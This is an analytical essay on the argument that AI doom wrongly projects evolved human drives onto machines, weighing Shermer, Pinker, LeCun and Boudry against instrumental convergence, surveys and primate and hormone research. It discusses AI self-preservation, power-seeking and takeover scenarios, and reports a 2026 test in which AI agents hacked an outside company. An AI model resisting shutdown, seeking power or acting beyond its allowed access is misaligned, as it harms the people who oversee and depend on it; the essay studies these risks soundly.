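# The false-analogy objection to AI doom: whether arguments from evolved human nature apply to machine intelligence

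## What the objection says

AI doom is the view that advanced artificial intelligence may kill humanity or permanently disempower it. People who hold this view disagree about how it would happen, but most of their scenarios include a machine that keeps itself running when its owners want to stop it, or that gathers far more resources and control than its task called for. Critics who raise the false-analogy objection reply that humans seek survival and dominance because natural selection built those drives into them, and that machines have no such history. They say that a person who expects a clever machine to want power is projecting, or ascribing human motives to it without evidence that it has them.

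### The objection in its authors' words

The objection takes its name from Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine. His 2017 Scientific American column, *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, gave four reasons for doubting AI doom. The third was that doomsday scenarios often depend on a "false analogy between natural intelligence and artificial intelligence". He had used the phrase two years earlier in answering a question from the website Edge about machines that think. He argued there that evolution gave people emotions as shortcuts. People eat when they are hungry without computing calories, and they get jealous without first working out how raising someone else's child would reduce their genetic success. Nobody has designed such emotions into computers, so Shermer concluded that it would "never occur to them" to act against us.

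Nearly 200 people answered the Edge question (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*), including the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Shermer's column quotes. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) wrote that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He defined intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and argued that the goal has to come from somewhere else. He attributed despots and serial killers to natural selection acting on "testosterone-sensitive circuits in a certain species of primate". He also found it telling that few people who predict doom imagine an AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems and with no wish to dominate anyone. At least some of what Pinker criticized was a view people actually held. In the same collection,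 the computer scientist Daniel Hillis predicted in *I Think, Therefore AI* (2015) that thinking machines will be, "like us", ambitious and hungry for power.

The longest of the early versions is *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They argued that people mistakenly link intelligence with dominance because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain social rank and reproduce. LeCun and Zador held that intelligence is a tool, like horns or claws, and doesn't itself create a drive to dominate. In their view, AI systems had no need of a survival instinct because they never went through natural selection, and AI "can serve whatever goals we set for it".

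Shermer thinks machines lack emotion, Pinker thinks they lack the brain circuits behind dominance, and LeCun and Zador think they lack the survival instinct. Shermer's version is the easiest to answer, because a machine can do harm without hating anyone. His own column describes an example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximizer. In this thought experiment, an AI built to make paperclips runs out of raw material and starts using any atoms within reach, including those in human bodies. Shermer replied that a computer that "wants" to do this must have emotions. That seems wrong, because a chess program can usefully be said to pursue checkmate, and nobody supposes that it feels anything.

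The philosopher Maarten Boudry restated the objection in a 2026 essay for Human Progress, a website on long-run trends in human welfare. He argued that until recently, every goal-directed agent people had met was a product of natural selection, so they assume digital agents will have the same kind of goals. Boudry is a more useful opponent than Shermer because he grants that the main rival argument needs "no malice, no lust for power, no emotions at all", and tries to answer it anyway. Amanda Gefter made a related argument in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), that tales of machines with a will to survive reveal more about the tellers than about language models, the text-predicting systems behind today's chatbots.

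Pinker has not changed his view on this either. In September 2026 the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined and instead published *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). According to a summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, he still held that scenarios such as the paperclip maximizer confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. He published a follow-up essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), in November and appeared on Shermer's podcast a few days later. The first topic listed in the episode notice, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (2026), is whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power.

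LeCun's case is less tidy. The Decoder, a news site, reported his claim that the drive to dominate has "absolutely nothing to do with intelligence" and his view that survival and reproduction will not be an AI's primary goals. More recently he has argued from engineering. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked him about a July 2026 incident in which AI agents from the company OpenAI, during a test, hacked Hugging Face, a company outside the test. LeCun blamed badly designed containment and said that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". This defends the agents against the charge that they had a lust for power, but it does little to address the worry that a machine might cause damage while pursuing an assigned goal, which is what many defenders of AI doom have in mind.

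### Why a survival instinct is an adaptation

Natural selection happens wherever inherited differences between individuals affect how many offspring they have. Traits that help their bearers reproduce become more common over the generations, without anyone choosing them. An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped the ancestors who had it reproduce.

A survival instinct is a plain case. An antelope that bolts at the smell of a lion will on average live longer than one that stays to look, and will leave more young, some of which inherit the tendency to bolt. After enough generations nearly all antelopes bolt. The animal does not need to know why. As Boudry puts the general point, evolution equips creatures with nearer goals, such as food, safety, sex and status, which in ancestral conditions tended to lead to reproduction. Reproduction is what counts, and the exceptions show it: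 a honeybee dies when it stings, and a male praying mantis may end up as his mate's meal. (LeCun and Zador write of the "propagation of the species", a phrase that most evolutionary biologists would avoid, since selection mostly works through individuals and their genes.)

A dominance drive, meaning a motive to rank above or control others for its own sake, spreads only where high rank brings a reproductive advantage. LeCun and Zador mention that male elephants fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate, while female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies. The example supports their claim that animals can be intelligent without a drive to dominate, but it also counts against their article's subtitle, which says the survival instinct "leads to the impulse to dominate others". Female elephants presumably want to stay alive as much as males do. If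 so, a survival instinct can also exist without a drive to dominate, and an argument that machines will lack that drive does not establish whether they will protect themselves. Boudry quotes Pinker's line that women are the proof that high intelligence can evolve without the urge to conquer, but recognizes in a footnote that women still have an instinct for self-preservation and will not let others tamper with their goals.

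### Goals, and two theses about them

The rest of the dispute uses a few terms from outside biology. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues in order to achieve something else. For someone who saves money to travel, saving is an instrumental goal, and travel is the final goal or at least closer to one.

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A very capable system could aim to cure cancer or to count grains of sand, and an observer could not tell which from its intelligence alone.

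Instrumental convergence is the claim that many different final goals give an agent reason to adopt the same instrumental goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Boudry credits the argument to Bostrom and Stephen Omohundro, and quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." The robot in Russell's example keeps itself running because it can't deliver coffee if it is switched off, not because it values its own existence.

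Self-preservation, applied to machines, means behaviour that keeps a system running or unmodified, whether or not the system feels or wants anything. Power-seeking means acting to gain resources, options or control beyond what the task was meant to involve. Neither definition requires a motive, so a machine with no dominance drive could still show both behaviours.

### The argument in premises

Put in order, the objection runs as follows.

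1. Humans seek dominance because natural selection favoured ancestors who sought it.
2. Natural selection did not produce machines.
3. Intelligence alone supplies no goals.
4. So there is no reason to expect intelligent machines to seek dominance.

Defenders of AI doom can accept the claim about human history without weakening their argument. Boudry adds that culture shapes human motives to an unusual degree, which complicates the claim but doesn't refute it. The claim that natural selection did not produce machines is true of the past, if selection means a process that acts on organisms over millions of years. It is still disputed whether a similar process could act on AI systems that people copy, modify and discard.

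The claim that intelligence supplies no goals is the most interesting of the three, because both sides make it. Pinker comes close to stating the orthogonality thesis when he writes that "being smart is not the same as wanting something", and Boudry uses the word "orthogonal" himself. Defenders of the doom argument rely on the same thesis to argue that a superintelligent system need not be kind or wise. If the thesis is right, intelligence alone gives a system neither a wish to rule people nor a wish to look after them, and we can't infer from the thesis which goals a real system will have.

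The conclusion does not follow from these premises alone, which establish only that a machine will not get a dominance drive from an ancestral history or from sheer intelligence. To reach "no reason to expect", a critic also needs the premise that there is no other source. Flight, for example, is an adaptation, and LeCun and Zador list it as one, but aircraft fly without having ancestors in the relevant sense. A critic can fairly reply that engineers wanted aircraft to fly, whereas hardly anyone wants a machine that seizes power. The defender of AI doom therefore has to describe a source that would produce the drive even though nobody intended it.

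### A weak conclusion and a strong one

Critics draw two conclusions from this argument. The weaker one is that a particular case for AI doom fails, because the fact that clever humans seek power doesn't show that clever machines will. The stronger one is that AI doom is unlikely.

The premises support the weak conclusion well. Anyone who reasons as Hillis did, from "like us" to "hungry for power", needs to explain why the likeness would hold. But the critics' wording often shifts between the two conclusions. Pinker wrote in 2015 that megalomania is "not an inevitable feature of intelligent systems", and in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019) that no law of complex systems makes intelligent agents turn ruthless. Both statements deny only that the bad outcome must happen. According to IT之家, Alexander puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 20 per cent,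 and someone with that estimate can agree with both statements. LeCun and Zador go further and claim that a sentient AI "wouldn't" want to take over the world.

Pinker seems to have noticed that the argument about motives answers only some fears about AI. In the 2019 essay he separates the fear that machines will want to subjugate people from the fear that they will pursue an assigned goal with no regard for side effects. He uses the evolutionary argument only against the first. Against the second he makes two arguments that don't depend on natural selection: that no engineers clever enough to build such a system would be foolish enough to hand it control without testing it, and that a system brilliant enough to be dangerous would understand what people meant.

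### Four routes to the same behaviour

There are at least four ways a machine could come to act as if it wanted survival or power, without inheriting anything from a primate.

If AI systems vary, and those best at getting copied or avoiding deletion spread, selection will make those traits common, as it did in animals. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that competition between developers already has this effect. Boudry disputes that and compares current AI development to the breeding of domestic animals. But he concedes that blind selection, in which no one chooses what gets copied, would produce machines that resist being switched off.

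Russell's coffee robot illustrates means-end reasoning, the route that is hardest for the objection to rebut because it is consistent with all three premises. The machine has no evolutionary past, and its intelligence supplies no goals. People give it a goal, and it works out that it cannot achieve that goal if it is shut down. Boudry's main reply is that goals in well-designed systems will be conditional and limited in time, so the machine will never start reasoning this way.

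A third possibility is that systems acquire goals in training that nobody chose. LeCun and Zador write of goals that "we set", but developers of modern systems do not quite specify goals directly. In one common method, discussed in LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a language model produces many outputs, people rate them, and the system adjusts its internal parameters so that outputs like the good ones score higher. The ratings apply to behaviour, so the system ends up pursuing, if it pursues anything, whatever goals happened to produce well-rated behaviour, and these may not be the goals the raters had in mind. In the podcast episode *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Spencer Greenberg interviews the AI safety advocate Nate Soares about the "alien drives" that might emerge from such a process, in systems that people have "grown" rather than "crafted".

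The last route is imitation of human text. Language models learn from writing mostly by people, who write a great deal about ambition, fear of death, blackmail and revenge. The objection's first premise, that humans evolved these drives, counts against it here because it explains why they are so common in human writing. A model trained to continue that writing may reproduce the behaviour without any natural selection of its own. Boudry accepts that models can imitate human lying and manipulation, and that this is a real danger, but he denies that the imitation expresses any stable goal.

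A critic who wants only the weak conclusion can ignore all of this, but one who wants the strong conclusion from the evolutionary argument has to close all four routes or show that whatever comes through them is too slight to matter. Suppose, for illustration, that someone is 90 per cent confident about closing each route and that the four are independent. The chance that all four stay closed is then 0.9^4, or about 66 per cent. Independence is doubtful, since careful design might close several at once, and that would raise the figure. An open route would lead to catastrophe only if the system were capable enough to do great harm and people failed to stop it. That dependence on further conditions was the first of the four reasons in Shermer's column.

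The critics always meant the argument about motives to be one of several. In 2015 Pinker also argued that progress in AI was "hype-defyingly slow" and that it was "bizarre" to think that designers would not build in safeguards as they went. IT之家 reports that by September 2026 he had admitted that he underestimated how capable language models would become and did not foresee how recklessly AI companies would release their products. Those admissions weaken the two arguments that did not depend on evolution, so a critic who still wants the strong conclusion must rely more on the claim about motives.

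## Whether people who fear AI are projecting: texts and surveys

The charge of projection is about believers in AI doom rather than machines, so anyone can compare it with what those believers write and say. This comparison has limits, because people can project without noticing it.

### What the writers say

The charge of projection fits one of the founding texts badly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and probably the best-known believer in AI doom, devoted a good part of his 2008 chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* to warning readers against anthropomorphism, or ascribing human qualities to things that aren't human. One of his examples is the old science-fiction magazine cover on which an alien monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist had assumed that a creature with a different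 evolutionary history would be attracted to women as human men are. Yudkowsky argued that nobody can predict what an AI will want from its intelligence alone. The chapter appeared seven years before Shermer and Pinker answered the Edge question.

In his Human Progress essay, Maarten Boudry argues that many doom stories tacitly rely on projection by comparing AI with evolved creatures, such as humans facing gorillas. He quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who wrote in *Nexus* that "the alpha predator is likely to be AI", and the economics blogger Noah Smith, who hopes that AIs will keep us as "well-cared-for pets" after subjugating us.

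One way to test such phrases is to remove the image and see whether the claim still makes sense. Harari's mostly does, since someone could argue that the most capable agent on Earth is likely to be an AI, and that what happens to everyone else will depend on what it does, without supposing that the AI has an appetite for prey. Smith's holds up less well, because people keep pets for the enjoyment of their company, and a machine without that motive has no obvious reason to keep any. Smith is an optimist, though, so his example shows that human psychology can enter comforting predictions as well as frightening ones.

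Boudry also makes a subtler charge that is harder to dismiss. He thinks defenders of AI doom project the structure of human goals onto machines even when they leave out the content. A person's goals persist from one situation to the next, whereas a chess program's "goal" of winning doesn't extend beyond the game. Somebody could avoid ascribing malice, lust or ambition to a machine and still assume, without argument, that it will have persistent goals. A reader looking only for human-like motives would miss that assumption.

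### Reasons people give in interviews

A few quotations can't show how common projection is, but *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) offers something closer to a count. It draws on interviews from nearly all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a show on science and technology, from April 2018 to March 2026. Language models summarized what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, then broke the summary into chains of reasoning, each made up of a conclusion and its supporting premises, including those the guest left unstated. Two models did each task independently, and a third compared and merged their work. This produced 1,943 conclusions, of which 209 concerned existential risk: 106 pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral.

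The models also grouped chains that relied on the same causal story. The pessimistic side of the existential-risk debate had 32 such stories, covering 115 chains. The last column of this table is a rough attempt to sort these stories by whether they need a human-like motive. Koçak and colleagues did not sort them this way, but their descriptions are detailed enough to try it.

| Pessimistic story | Chains | Human-like motive needed? |
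|---|---|---|
| A misaligned superintelligence pursues goals that leave no room for people | 14 | No |
| Technology in general outgrows human control | 11 | No |
| A self-improving AI escapes and pursues its own expansion or objectives | 10 | Unclear |
| AI progress outruns safety work | 9 | No |
| A far more intelligent AI can exploit people, who cannot resist it | 6 | Unclear |
| AI minds are too alien for people to understand or predict | 5 | No |
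| Hostile machines rise up against their makers | 4 | Yes |
| Competition favours aggressive, self-copying AI | 2 | Yes, but with a cause supplied |
| The other 24 stories | 54 | Mostly no |

Only the hostile uprising, which the models themselves labelled as the pattern of *The Terminator* and *Frankenstein*, clearly fits the critics' objection. It accounts for 4 of the 115 chains, or about 3 per cent. If every doubtful case is also counted as projection, the total is 22, or 19 per cent. In the "alien minds" chains, the worry is that the machine will be nothing like us, which is the opposite of projection. Seven of the chains in the last row concern people using AI to dominate other people, and people really do have a drive to dominate.

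The same data give more support to Boudry's subtler charge. In the most common story, the misaligned superintelligence has no malice but does hold on to its goals. A count of arguments cannot settle whether that assumption is a projection or a reasonable forecast.

On the optimistic side, 6 chains from 5 speakers rest on the objection's claim that AI lacks evolved drives. Optimists more often relied on there being no credible near-term path to superintelligence (10 chains) or on the real danger being human misuse (8). Even LeCun, who co-wrote one of the objection's best-known statements, can disagree with a pessimist without using it. Koçak and colleagues compared one of his arguments with one by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. They traced the disagreement to three questions, none of them about motives: whether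 capabilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether other AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures is any guide when a failure can't be undone.

The method may make the guests' reasoning look better than it was. About three quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one premise that the guest never stated, and the models filled these in on the assumption that the guest was reasoning coherently. A guest who vaguely imagined a resentful robot could therefore be credited with a tidier argument than the one in his head. Two doctoral students checked 200 chains and accepted 196 without reservation, but they compared the chains with the summaries, which don't record anyone's mental images. The researchers acknowledge that they analyze expressed reasoning, which need not match the private reasoning behind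 an opinion. Podcast guests are also unusually practised at giving reasons.

### Experts who expect drives, and what they have read

Survey researchers can at least ask everyone the same question. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and got 111 responses, about two thirds of them from academics. He asked how far they agreed with nine statements about AI risk and how well they knew certain technical terms.

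The answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals or drives of their own, that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, and that talk of catastrophe overstates the danger. Others saw it as an uncontrollable agent and tended to agree that "self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge" in advanced systems and that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

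Overall, 51 per cent agreed with the statement about emerging drives, but 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the term, and 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract gives 21 per cent as the share who had "heard of" it, which doesn't match its results.) If the 51 and 63 per cent figures describe the same respondents, they add up to 114 per cent, so at least 14 per cent expected the drives without knowing the standard argument for them.

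That gives the critics their best case in any of this material. People who expect machines to want survival but can't name the argument for it may be imagining themselves in the machine's place, or they may know the argument without its name, since Russell's line about fetching coffee is much better known than the technical term. The phrase "spontaneously emerge" also doesn't distinguish a drive wanted for its own sake from an instrumental goal, so a person who projects and a person who has worked through the means-end reasoning would both tick "agree".

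The breakdown by profession fits the critics' view less well. On a scale from 1 to 5, AI safety researchers averaged 3.71 on the emergence of drives, only slightly above academics (3.35) and people in industry (3.36). On whether we can always just turn off our AIs, the averages were 1.29, 2.93 and 2.71 respectively. The most worried group therefore differed from the others much more in its doubts about control than in its belief in drives. This is weak evidence, because the sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme.

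Field concludes that scepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the literature than from disagreeing with it, which favours the people who fear AI. His evidence is thin. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the view that people overstate catastrophic risk, so it accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation (0.23² ≈ 0.05). The cause could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Field also had his respondents read a short passage, which for some was an excerpt by Russell on the dangers of AI and for others a magazine article that never mentioned them. He found no significant difference in how the groups' opinions changed.

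Fear of a rogue machine is fairly common among the public, but people seldom mention it first. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) collected fears from 330 US adults. Lost jobs came up 144 times, AI becoming uncontrollable 49 times, and AI gaining consciousness 19 times. Direct questions get a stronger response, with 48 per cent of US adults in a 2023 survey agreeing that AI is a likely cause of human extinction. Neither result shows what kind of machine the respondents had in mind.

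### Whether seeing a mind makes people afraid

If projection drives the fear, people who see more of a human mind in an AI should generally find AI more threatening. Researchers can test this by changing how they describe a machine. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports four such experiments with 2,702 US adults. Participants read about Corion, a fictional office assistant. In one version, Corion was autonomous. It could turn itself on, and it once abandoned its calculations to read about wind and heat. In another, it was sentient. It had moods and emotions, and felt "intense pleasure" at a cool breeze. Control groups read that Corion lacked these capacities. All participants then rated Corion's mind and said how harmful they thought AI in general might be.

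In the first experiment, people who read about the autonomous Corion rated AI as more harmful by about half a point on a seven-point scale. The effect size, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group, was d = 0.28. If one person were picked at random from each group, the person from the autonomy group would give the higher harm rating about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. Pauketat and colleagues found the effect again in two later experiments, but in the largest, with 1,451 people, it explained only about 0.3 per cent of the variation.

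In the experiment that tested sentience alone, it had a very large effect on how much mind people saw in Corion (d = 2.14) and a small one on perceived harm (d = 0.32). The effect on harm disappeared in both of the larger experiments, although people still saw far more mind in the sentient Corion. A simple version of the projection theory predicts that people should fear the machine with feelings most. Describing a machine that changes its own goals did reliably raise the harm ratings, but people hardly need to anthropomorphize such a machine to worry about it.

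But these experiments don't test projection, because the participants had just read a list of Corion's capacities and so had evidence to go on. A direct test would measure how prone each person is to anthropomorphize and compare that with how much the person fears AI. Pauketat and colleagues measured this tendency in two experiments, with questions such as whether a tree has a mind of its own, but they used it as a statistical control. The effects of the descriptions changed little when they controlled for it.

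Existing theory gives little basis for predicting what a direct test would find. Curșeu and Radu (2026), in *Beyond the Machine*, say that existing frameworks give limited guidance on how human-like features of AI turn into perceived threats. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) studies chatbots used for decisions such as investing. Its first hypothesis is only that seeing a chatbot as human-like will affect perceived risk, without specifying whether it will raise or lower it.

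### Explaining the fear by evolution

Some critics try to explain why people believe in AI doom rather than examine what believers say. According to this kind of debunking argument, human minds evolved in a way that would make machine threats compelling whether or not they were real.

The mechanism usually proposed is agency detection. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a bush moving in the wind. An ancestor who mistook the bush for a predator wasted a little effort, but one who failed to notice a real predator might have died. Suppose missing a predator was 99 times as harmful as a false alarm. Running would then be the better choice whenever the chance of a predator was above 1 per cent, and nearly all alarms would be false. Selection would therefore favour people who tended to see agents even where there were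 none.

Bracanović (2026), in *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip*, applies this to people who study the ethics of AI. He argues that "Stone-Age" mechanisms lead them to see agents where there are none, to treat merely emotive situations as moral problems, and to spread alarming information too readily, and that their profession rewards them for finding new problems. He mainly criticizes the wide range of worries in the field, such as algorithmic bias and the dilemmas of self-driving cars, so his argument applies to AI doom only by extension. He admits that no studies have examined whether AI ethicists overdetect agency, and that he can't support the hypothesis with concrete data. As part of his evidence that alarm about AI has become excessive, he notes that "AI apocalypse" returns more Google results than "nuclear apocalypse".

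Even if he is right about the psychology, it would be a genetic fallacy to infer that AI is safe because the fear of it has a disreputable origin. A genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging whether a belief is true by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. He was right about the ring, although daydreams are an unreliable source of chemistry.

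A careful debunker claims less, namely that the feeling of threat is not evidence. Bayes' rule shows how far this gets him:

odds of danger after noticing the fear = odds before × P(fear if dangerous) / P(fear if not dangerous)

If evolved minds would fear clever machines whether or not the machines were dangerous, the fear is about equally likely in both cases. The ratio of the two probabilities is then close to 1, so the fear neither raises nor lowers the odds of AI doom. Someone who believed in AI doom only because a film frightened them should drop the belief, but someone who believes it because of an argument still has that reason.

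The claim that people overdetect agency in AI also assumes that the agency isn't there, which this kind of debunking can't establish. Bracanović simply asserts that current systems lack intentions, emotions and desires. He may be right, but that is the question in dispute, at least for intentions and for future systems. Freire and colleagues are more careful and note that not every psychological attribution to an artificial system is necessarily mistaken.

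The same kind of explanation works just as well on people who aren't afraid. Six of the pessimistic chains that Koçak and colleagues collected attribute the lack of concern to complacency and denial, because people don't feel the danger in their gut and nothing terrible has happened yet. Three optimistic chains attribute the fear to science fiction or to the status anxiety of clever men. Agency detection could also produce false comfort. By Bracanović's account, it responds to cues such as symmetrical bodies and seemingly goal-directed movement, and a rack of servers has neither. A chatbot does give social cues, but they are mostly friendly, and people who take them at face value end up treating it as a confidant.

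## Intelligence and dominance in animals and people

Critics who separate intelligence from the drive to dominate usually cite examples from biology. LeCun and Zador point to elephants and orangutans. They add that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence, and that people who seek power are rarely the smartest. Pinker's example is women. The research broadly supports most of these claims, but it is more mixed than the essays suggest, and the testosterone claim has the weakest support.

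### Clever animals with and without hierarchies

LeCun and Zador are right about female Asian elephants. Shermin de Silva and colleagues (2017) studied them in a Sri Lankan national park and found no clear dominance hierarchy. But female African savannah elephants do have one, with older females generally outranking younger ones, and there is no obvious reason to think that either species is much more intelligent than the other. De Silva and colleagues attributed the difference to food, which was more plentiful and reliable in the Sri Lankan park than on the savannah, so the Asian elephants had less to gain by fighting over it.

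Orangutans fit the claim less well. Females mostly live apart and males fight over them, but in 2016 field researchers in Borneo described a female who fatally attacked another female with a male's help. One case doesn't overturn the generalization, but "females do not seek dominance" is too strong.

Chimpanzees and bonobos make a better test, because they are each other's closest relatives and have brains of similar size. The anthropologist Richard Wrangham argued in 1996, as Scientific American's *Do Women Want to Be Oppressed?* recounts, that men share with chimpanzees an innate tendency to aggression in groups. Bonobos are just as closely related to us. Michael Wilson and colleagues (2014) compiled the known and suspected killings from decades of fieldwork on both species. They counted 152 in 18 chimpanzee communities, over a combined 426 years of observation, and one suspected killing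 in 4 bonobo communities over 92 years. That works out at roughly one killing every three years in a chimpanzee community. (Bonobos aren't gentle in every respect. Maud Mouginot and colleagues reported in 2024 that males at their bonobo sites got into more everyday fights than male chimpanzees did.)

Dominance also occurs in animals with very little intelligence. The phrase "pecking order" comes from studies of hens by the Norwegian zoologist Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe in the early 1920s, and female paper wasps fight for rank in the nest. Quillette's *Irrational AI-nxiety*, an essay by a psychologist who thinks fear of AI is an evolved bias, contrasts pandas, sloths and baleen whales with wasps and centipedes, which are far stupider and more vicious. But anyone can pick animals to suit a conclusion, and comparing chimpanzees, wolves and killer whales with sheep would suggest the opposite.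 The psychologist himself allows that predators may tend to be more intelligent, since hunting is harder than grazing. Even so, there are exceptions in both directions.

### Testosterone

From their animal examples, LeCun and Zador conclude in Scientific American that dominance-seeking is "more correlated with testosterone than with intelligence". The hormone clearly matters in many male animals. In the nineteenth century, the researcher Berthold found that young cockerels whose testes he removed did not develop the usual male aggression, while cockerels given a transplanted testis did. Geniole and Carré (2018) report that male chimpanzees' testosterone and competition with one another both rise when a female who has already borne young is ovulating. High-ranking males also tend to have more testosterone among chimpanzees, gorillas and bearded capuchins, according to *Minimally invasive biomarkers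 in human and non‐human primate evolutionary biology*, although that correlation alone doesn't establish which one raises the other.

In people, testosterone is only weakly linked to aggression. *Is testosterone linked to human aggression?*, a meta-analysis by Geniole, Bird and colleagues, pooled the results of earlier studies and found a correlation of 0.054 between resting testosterone and aggression, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. The correlation was 0.002 in women and 0.071 in men, which accounts for about half of one per cent of the variation in men's aggression (0.071² ≈ 0.005). Changes in testosterone, such as a rise during a contest, were more strongly correlated with aggression, at 0.162 in men and 0.010 in women. Only the experiments that gave people testosterone test cause and effect directly, and their estimate was 0.046, with a confidence interval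 that included zero.

Testosterone can probably make men more aggressive at doses well above the normal range, but differences within the normal range predict very little about aggression. *Anabolic-androgenic steroid administration increases self-reported aggression in healthy males* pooled randomized trials and found the effect stated in its title. *The Role of Testosterone in the Elderly*, a review, puts the total at 12 trials with 562 men. In one experiment the review describes, 600 milligrams a week for six weeks increased manic and aggressive responses in healthy men. Another experiment gave 200 milligrams a week to men with low testosterone and found no increase in aggression.

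All of that concerns aggression, but people can also seek rank without violence. Some researchers have proposed that testosterone promotes status-seeking only in people with low levels of cortisol, a stress hormone. Dekkers, Agelink and colleagues (2019), in *A meta-analytical evaluation of the dual-hormone hypothesis*, pooled data from 8,538 people and found an interaction between the two hormones of only −0.061, and signs that journals had favoured positive results. Grebe, Del Giudice and colleagues (2019), in *Testosterone, cortisol, and status-striving personality features*, analysed data from 718 people that their laboratories had collected for other purposes and found no robust interaction.

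In the largest and most recent experiment, *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences*, Dreber, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) gave 1,000 men either a placebo or a dose of a type of testosterone gel known to raise blood levels by 60 to 80 per cent. In one task, the men chose between a fixed rate of pay and a tournament. Men on testosterone chose the tournament 1.9 percentage points more often, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −4.1 to 7.9. None of the nine effects the researchers had predicted appeared. The trial can't rule out effects of long exposure or of testosterone before birth, and the hormone's effects may also depend on circumstances in ways that a one-off economic game can't capture. Inoue, Burriss and colleagues (2023), in *Testosterone promotes dominance behaviors in the Ultimatum Game after players' status increases*,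 describe testosterone as promoting whatever behaviour suits a person's current status.

LeCun and Zador's sentence is therefore a poor description of people, but their argument doesn't need it. Even if the sentence were true, it wouldn't give us reason to worry less about machines. Testosterone is one way vertebrate bodies adjust behaviour that evolved for other reasons, and competition for rank among paper wasps doesn't depend on testes. A computer's lack of hormones is therefore poor evidence about how it will behave.

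### Whether the powerful are the smartest

LeCun and Zador wrote that people who seek power are rarely the smartest, but most of the research is about who gets power. The Decoder's *'Apex species': Humans remain in control as AI gets smarter* reports that LeCun has also argued that the smartest person in a company doesn't automatically become the boss.

Intelligence helps people become leaders, but the link is loose. *Intelligence and leadership* (2004), a meta-analysis of 151 samples, found a correlation of 0.21 between the two. It rose to 0.27 after a correction for range restriction, which tends to shrink a correlation when the people in a sample are similar. Part of the link may reflect impressions, because leadership correlated more strongly with how intelligent people seemed than with their scores on written tests. If leadership were a normally distributed trait, a correlation of 0.27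 would mean that the top 1 per cent of leaders averaged about 2.67 standard deviations above the mean in leadership but only 2.67 × 0.27 ≈ 0.72 above it in intelligence, an IQ of about 111.

Swedish chief executives score only slightly higher. In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer used military test results for 1.3 million Swedish men, 26,000 of whom later ran companies. The military tested nearly every man at 18. The median chief executive of a large firm was in the top 17 per cent of men for cognitive ability, and 17 per cent of these executives were in the top 4 per cent. Men in that top 4 per cent were therefore about four times as common among these executives as among Swedish men in general, but they were still a small minority.

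A score from an interview with a psychologist was a better predictor of who became a chief executive. The psychologist looked for emotional stability, persistence, initiative and a willingness to take responsibility. These traits are closer to motivation than to intelligence, though none is a drive for dominance. Science Norway reports that the researchers also wondered whether many of the smartest people don't want the job. If so, the critics have a good example of intelligence without a desire for power.

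But these studies compare people with other people, who differ much less from one another in intelligence than people differ from gorillas. In a group of people and gorillas, the people would hold all the power, and nobody could have predicted this from differences in test scores among the people. The low correlations show that small advantages in intelligence don't reliably lead to power, but they are much weaker evidence about what a very large advantage would do for an agent with a reason to use it.

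### Women

Pinker's example of women is strongest on violence, where the sexes differ greatly. According to the United Nations, about nine in ten homicide suspects worldwide are men, and males made up 92 per cent of the attackers in the chimpanzee killings that Wilson and colleagues compiled. Men and women hardly differ in average intelligence, so intelligence can't explain the difference in violence between them.

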